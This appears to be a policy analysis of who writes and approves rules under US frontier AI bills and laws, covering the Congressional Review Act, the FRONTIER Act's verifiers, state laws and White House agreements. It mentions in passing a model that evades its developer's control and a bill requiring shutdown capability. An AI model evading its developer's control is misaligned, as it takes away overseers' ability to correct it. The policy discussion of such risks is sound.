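Joint resolutions of disapproval are much weaker than the old legislative veto because they must be presented to the president. A president who supports a rule will normally veto a resolution against it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities after the midterm elections at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats would therefore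 need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to overturn a rule that President Trump wanted to keep.

Congress could instead require a joint resolution of approval before a rule takes effect. The REINS Act, which has passed one house in some past Congresses but has never become law, would require this for all major rules. Either house could then stop a rule by not voting for it. Critics think this would in effect bring back the one-house veto. Supporters reply that agencies would only have the power to propose major rules, not make them, and Congress is always free to ignore a proposal. No court has decided the question. A new AI law could reduce the constitutional risk by specifying that the regulator only proposes a code and Congress enacts it. But a budget dispute could then delay the code even if most members supported it.

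### The Congressional Review Act

The main fast-track law is the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must report their final rules to Congress, and members then have 60 days to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains. Opponents cannot filibuster the resolution in the Senate, so a simple majority is enough to pass it. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no effect and the agency may not issue a "substantially similar" one unless Congress authorises it, whereas Ofcom must prepare another code after a rejection.

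Calling a code "guidance" would not necessarily protect it. In 2018 Congress used the Act to overturn a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on discrimination in car loans. The usual deadline had not started to run because the bureau had not reported the bulletin to Congress.

The table is based on Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) and *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

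| President | Resolutions signed | Resolutions vetoed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term to 11 December 2025 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 17 |

Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules over roughly the same period (Ballotpedia, *Congressional Review Act*), so Congress overturned about 0.04% of them. The total may have risen since. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reported in February that the effort to widen the Act's use showed no sign of slowing.

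Nearly all the successful resolutions came soon after the presidency changed parties, and they overturned the previous administration's rules. The first, in 2001, overturned a workplace safety standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries, which regulators had finished in the last months of Bill Clinton's presidency. Congress has never overridden a veto of one of these resolutions.

If an agency reports a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, Congress can challenge it again in the next session. Suppose a regulator issued the invented code on dangerous capabilities in October of an election year, and the other party won the presidency and both houses. The new majority could cancel the whole code in the spring, including the parts it liked, and the regulator could not issue a similar one without a new law. A regulator that wants its code to last therefore has a good reason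 to finish it by the spring before an election.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has considered applying a disapproval procedure to exports of AI chips. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration upended a long-standing consensus between the parties on keeping the best chips from China. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving certain exports to China, Russia and several other countries. Congress could then block an export by joint resolution within 30 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

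FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compared this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The comparison suggests that Congress would rarely block anything. The arms-sales law originally let both houses stop a sale without the President, but after *Chadha*, Congress had to change it to require a joint resolution. Congress has never stopped a sale that way. In 2019 both houses voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

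The activist Laura Loomer objected that the chip bill "hands veto power to Congress", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). She also warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China. Neither claim fits the bill as introduced, because the President could veto a resolution against a sale and Congress could not use such a resolution to approve one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post saying the bill would limit Trump's authority over exports. That is partly true, since officials would have to give notice and wait. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying points.

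A stronger objection is that export controls can help foreign competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled that the satellite export restrictions he voted for in 1998 encouraged foreign firms to build satellites without American parts. He feared the same would happen with chips, and noted that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But this is mainly an argument against the restrictions, whoever decides on them. The 30-day review adds a smaller problem, because a customer could not be sure of a delivery until it ended.

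The bill has moved from votes on individual licences towards a ban. FDD Action (2026) said the Senate version required certifications and 30 days' notice and prohibited exports of the most capable chips to adversaries, but did not mention a vote to disapprove. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. She described a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, and also did not mention a power to block individual licences. A ban would give Congress more control, because it would need the President's signature only once. After that, officials could not license a banned chip even if the President wanted them to.

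### Approval before the government uses AI

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposed a similar default for some of the government's own uses of AI. He writes for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Congress would ban the executive branch from using AI in a few areas that are especially open to abuse, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. To use a system in one of these areas, the President would have to send Congress a detailed description of it, including its safeguards, its test results and who could operate it. Congress could demand changes before passing an ordinary law to permit the system.

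O'Keefe mainly argues that human staff limit what a president can do. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and they may fear prosecution if they obey it. An AI system might do the work of a whole department without any such hesitation. His example is a system that searches government records for crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could direct it at political opponents and leave its allies alone. The Senate already confirms department heads, and he thinks the design of a system that runs most of a department deserves at least as much attention.

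The proposal largely avoids the constitutional dispute over the REINS Act. Officials would have no authority to use AI in these areas until a law granted it, so a house of Congress that declined to act would not be overturning anything. A president might still claim that the Constitution gives the commander in chief some military powers that Congress cannot restrict this way.

O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical knowledge, and that Congress could stop the government from adopting useful tools. He would exempt testing and narrow AI systems, let Congress permit routine updates in advance, and give it a new research office with staff for each party. The office would help with expertise, but not with gridlock. Under his plan, a useful system would stay banned if Congress never voted on it, and the party out of power might prefer that. The risk of losing useful systems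 seems worth taking when they decide whom to investigate, because people could lose their liberty through a mistake. It would be harder to justify for a safety code that companies need in order to know how to comply with the law.

### When private bodies write the rules

A legislature might instead let an industry body write the code, as Australia does for some online services. The US Supreme Court has limited this since 1936, when it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. A private body can therefore draft rules if a public agency keeps the final decision.

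The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a nonprofit, drafts the standards for the American electricity grid, and they bind power companies only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The commission can send a standard back or order the nonprofit to address a particular problem, but it leaves the drafting to the nonprofit's engineers.

In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to regulate horse racing, with limited oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve the authority's safety and anti-doping rules if they were consistent with the law, even if it thought them unwise. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional in November 2022. Within six weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules itself. Three appeals courts then accepted the rule-making arrangement, but they disagreed about whether the authority could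 also enforce the rules.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court set those three decisions aside and told the lower courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case it had just decided on telephone subsidies. The Court had allowed a private company to calculate how much money the subsidies would need, because the Federal Communications Commission still made the decision. That ruling supports the older rule on drafting. An AI law that let a group of developers write binding tests would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if a regulator could reject a test for being too weak, as well as for breaking the law.

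### The President's control over regulators

White worried in 1983 that independent regulators would answer to nobody. Since then the President has gained much more control over them, but Congress has not regained its veto.

On 18 February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. Earlier presidents had exempted these agencies from that review. The order covered the Federal Reserve's regulation of banks but not its monetary policy.

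The Supreme Court then made it much harder for a regulator to resist the President. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that Congress could not stop the President from dismissing FTC commissioners without good cause, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The majority reasoned that an agency that makes binding rules for private parties is using the President's power, so the President must be able to remove its leaders. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the founders had disagreed about removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because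 of the Fed's distinct history.

A commission that wrote an AI code would therefore be in a weaker position than Ofcom, which a minister can direct only for listed reasons and normally in public. The President can press a commissioner to change a draft for any lawful reason, in private, and dismiss one who refuses.

*Slaughter* also makes it harder for Congress to overturn rules. In 2017 Congress and President Trump used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on arbitration. The bureau had issued the rule after Trump took office, but its director was an Obama appointee whom the law then protected from dismissal. Such cases should become rarer, because presidents can now replace the people who write rules they dislike. Most rules will therefore have the support of the President, who can veto a resolution to overturn them.

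Congress can still refuse to confirm the President's nominees or cut an agency's funding. It can also take back the agency's powers, although Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto that. Congress could also require a commission to approve a code by more than a simple majority, so that at least one member from the other party has to agree. The law would have to count all the commission's seats, including empty ones, because otherwise a president could meet the requirement by dismissing everyone who disagreed. Trump has dismissed Democratic members of several agencies, including some that protect people from unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

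## Who approves the rules in frontier AI laws and bills

The main federal bill on frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would leave its detailed rules to one official in the Commerce Department, without a vote in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill deals with catastrophic risks, meaning certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or one that evades its developer's control.

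The bill puts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Main duties | Who settles the detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier: has begun training a model that takes more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | Mostly the Act itself |
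| Large: also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check that it does | The developer, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department |
| Very large: also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate | The verifier, whose plan the Commerce Department must find adequate |

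### One official in the Commerce Department

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would make the rules. Most under secretaries need Senate approval, but the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this one. The bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The Secretary could therefore ask in private for changes to a draft and replace an Under Secretary who refused.

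The White House budget office could also send back a significant draft rule. The 1993 executive order that governs its reviews requires agencies to identify the changes they make at its suggestion. No such requirement covers changes the Secretary requests earlier, so the public would be less likely to learn about them.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the Act becomes law to make three sets of rules, covering the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this a "narrow" power. All the rules would have to go through notice and comment. The Online Safety Act lists people Ofcom must consult, but the bill has no such list for the Under Secretary.

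The 180-day deadline is very tight. A 60-day comment period, which is common, would take up a third of it. The budget office normally has up to 90 days to review a draft and can review it both before and after the public comments, so two full reviews would take up all of it. The department would also be hiring staff for a new office. Ofcom, an established regulator, needed 417 days to write its first codes.

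If the rules were late, some duties would start anyway. Large developers would need a framework a year after the Act became law, even if the Under Secretary had not said what a framework must contain. But very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to do the work. An Under Secretary who never licensed anybody could therefore stop the most demanding part of the Act from applying. The Under Secretary could do this without a vote, an order or an explanation, just as a British minister can hold up a workplace safety code by not acting on it.

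*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a way round this problem. It argues that the government should do the verifying at first, because there is no independent private market for verification yet, and hand the work over gradually if one develops. Congress could combine this with a fixed start date, after which the department would have to assess any developer that could not find a licensed verifier.

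The bill is also unclear about what happens to a company that ignores the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Trahan's office says that frameworks must conform to them. But the fines of up to $1 million a day are for violating section 4, which requires the frameworks and lists what they must contain without mentioning the minimum requirements. A developer could argue that it can't be fined for falling short of those requirements if its framework covers everything on the list, an ambiguity that one more sentence in the bill would remove.

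After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the Under Secretary from dismissal. It could still require the Senate to confirm the appointment, and the Secretary to publish any instruction about a draft rule. These changes would make it easier to see who had decided what, though they would not make the Under Secretary an independent regulator.

### Tests written by private verifiers

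The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, but an organisation seeking a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding that "every element" of its plan was adequate. This approval matters more than the general rules, because the plan determines how a company's precautions are tested. The approval also helps keep the bill within the constitutional limits on private rule-makers.

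Suppose two applicants plan to test whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology. One would run a supervised laboratory trial with 100 people, and the other would give the model a written quiz. If the Under Secretary licenses both, a developer can hire either, and the quiz will be much cheaper.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to improve the verifiers. He argues that no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that a verifier that did shoddy work could lose its licence. The first point is weak, since a developer may be happy with a verifier that is quick, competent and lenient. The second is more convincing, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for instance, technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned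 out to lack adequate safeguards and it had not warned of this. The quality of the tests would therefore depend heavily on how strict the Under Secretary was.

The public would have little part in these decisions. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish a verifier's plan or invite comments on it, although developers would later have to publish redacted assessment reports that describe the methods. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, but the Under Secretary could reject their advice without explaining why, whereas Britain's Information Commissioner must give reasons for rejecting a panel's recommendation.

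Verifiers would apply a partly political standard. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, and Congress would not have said how small the chance must be. A licensed verifier that got this badly wrong would also be largely immune from lawsuits. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, but a verifier that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" could not be guilty of that. Guidelines and recommendations do not need notice and comment, so the Under Secretary could extend this legal protection without consulting anyone.

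The bill has no similar rule of deemed compliance for developers. A developer that received a critical assessment would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommended corrections. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was enough, and the developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the Under Secretary.

The bill expressly fines developers for failing to reply, but not for declining to make the corrections. The verifier's power over corrections would therefore be close to a power to recommend them. The Under Secretary's rules must say when corrections become mandatory, but the bill's list of finable breaches does not mention those rules. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

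### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The office would have to review them at least every two years and publish its reasons. Any increase would take at least 180 days to come into effect.

This lets the Under Secretary release companies from the Act but leaves it to Congress to bring new ones in. The democratic argument for this is that a company brought under the Act faces new costs and penalties, so elected legislators should perhaps decide when that happens. But raising a threshold can also exempt a model that turns out to be dangerous, and Congress would not have to approve the change.

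The restriction also conflicts with the bill's own criteria, which require the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Suppose better algorithms let a company use 5 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that used to take 2 × 10^26. The criteria would support a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not set one. The company would owe no duties for that model until Congress passed another law.

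King wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the computing threshold. He would also let a model qualify based on its scores on benchmarks the Commerce Department chooses. He points out that a research company that had spent well over $10 billion but had no revenue yet would not count as very large, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. He would make either sufficient.

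The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold, subject to a kind of veto that the US Constitution does not allow. Congress could instead set a minimum and let the Under Secretary set the threshold anywhere above it.

### Emergency orders and reports to Congress

The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it after making a new finding. A developer could ask for a hearing and then challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

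If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using them would have to accompany the finding. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing them. Congress should make publication compulsory.

The bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit matters because in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, says this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He objected that the government had used powers designed for other purposes and given the company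 no due process. A future administration could still try to avoid the bill's procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction.

Under the bill, Congress would not have to approve anything, although it could use the Congressional Review Act to overturn the rules. Its committees would get a copy of each emergency order within three days and a report twice a year on how the emergency power was used. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would also report annually on safety incidents. GAO would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were of the AI industry. These reports would mainly help members decide whether to change the law.

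### The earlier draft and the unfinished rewrite

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The 269-page draft also covered education, research and the workforce, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The draft put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, in charge of overseeing verifiers. It would have moved CAISI out of the federal standards institute and given it $100 million a year. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. The new bill therefore gave the rule-maker a new title but no more independence. King is content to leave CAISI out of regulation, so that it can supply test methods while other officials handle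 licences and enforcement.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, mainly because of its rule-making powers. He argued that California cannot make a company publish more than a cursory safety framework, but that the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard. He acknowledged that this depended on the department's willingness to act, and that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally seemed sceptical about AI safety. Even so, he thought having the legal powers in place would help if the politics changed.

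He opposed the draft anyway because it would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states also objected, according to King. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. King quotes Bullock as later calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

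The Under Secretary has more power if the Act bars states from setting stricter rules, because a weak federal rule then also limits what California or New York can require. Otherwise, a state legislature that thinks the Under Secretary has been too lenient can pass a stricter law. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would give states a useful check on the federal rule-maker, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

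Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released its full text by the end of November, so it is not clear whether she would change who makes the rules.

The original bill has made little progress. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, but no hearing seems to have taken place. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could still veto it.

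### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the important decisions with the legislature. Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and no state agency has a general power to decide whether those frameworks are good enough. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. But the definitions can change only through the ordinary legislative process.

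Under this design, officials cannot quietly weaken the law or strengthen it. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. Requiring xAI to disclose more would take a new law. California's approach suits a short transparency law whose text rarely needs to change better than it would suit the detailed testing in the FRONTIER Act.

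New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties but lets the state's Department of Financial Services make some rules. The state senate must consent to the governor's choice of department head, though not to each rule. Bullock thought the department could in theory use its power to demand better frameworks. He doubted that a state financial regulator could do this as rigorously as a federal department, and thought there might be constitutional limits on how far it could regulate software companies based in California.

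Illinois went further than either by requiring outside audits, but its law does not expressly let anyone write rules for those audits. Auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards and best practices. Because this kind of audit is new, auditors will decide much of what those standards require, and they will be paid by the companies they audit. Bullock expected auditors to compete over who could cause their customers the least trouble. Consultation would not help, because there is no regulator to carry it out.

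### Other bills in Congress

Two other bills would give more power to security agencies. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After an incident, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, but it would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Rep. Lieu, who is carrying the bill, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

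Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA would then have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine each covered model before its release. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, so they would work more like conditions of approval.

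If the government misses its deadline, the bill lets the developer release the model. That protects companies from an indefinite wait, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. For a model that might help people make biological weapons, it would be safer to allow one more short extension if a senior official gave written reasons.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a fair criticism of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, since the most useful information about weapons is often secret. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department and can hardly explain its reasoning in public. Secret reviews may produce better tests for a few extreme dangers, but they make it harder to tell whether the tests are good.

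### Rules by agreement with the White House

While these bills are pending, the Trump administration has mostly relied on agreements with companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the head of the NSA) and the Homeland Security Secretary are responsible for this work, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

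These officials answer to the President, and a voluntary framework does not need notice and comment or a vote in Congress. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. ARI thinks a licensing scheme exists in practice, because in June the administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. If ARI is right, companies are subject to a form of approval whose rules the public cannot read.

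In September the President and leading AI companies signed a broader set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards.

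The Accord's main advantage is speed. Its standards are due 124 days after the signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first rules, and Congress would have to pass it first. Companies may also be more willing to follow standards they have agreed to. But the same companies have an interest in keeping the standards easy to meet, and no law requires the White House to consult anyone else. A later president could abandon the Accord without asking Congress, and companies that did not sign it have made no commitments under it.

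Publication would reduce these problems with very few drawbacks. If the White House published the draft standards, outside experts could point out weaknesses before the companies adopted the standards. Publication could also give the final standards some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their public promises.

### Britain's missing statute

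Britain has no Act specifically about frontier models. The AI Security Institute, which tests these models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a minister. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers powers over AI services, although both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in March 2025. The bill would require the minister to make regulations creating a separate AI Authority. The Authority would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, but would not write a safety code for frontier developers.

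Even this body's independence would depend on the minister's regulations, which could give it secure funding and its leaders fixed terms, or could let the minister appoint and dismiss them at will. A bill meant to create an independent regulator for frontier AI would do better to settle those points in the Act itself, so that a minister could not change them without a new law from Parliament.
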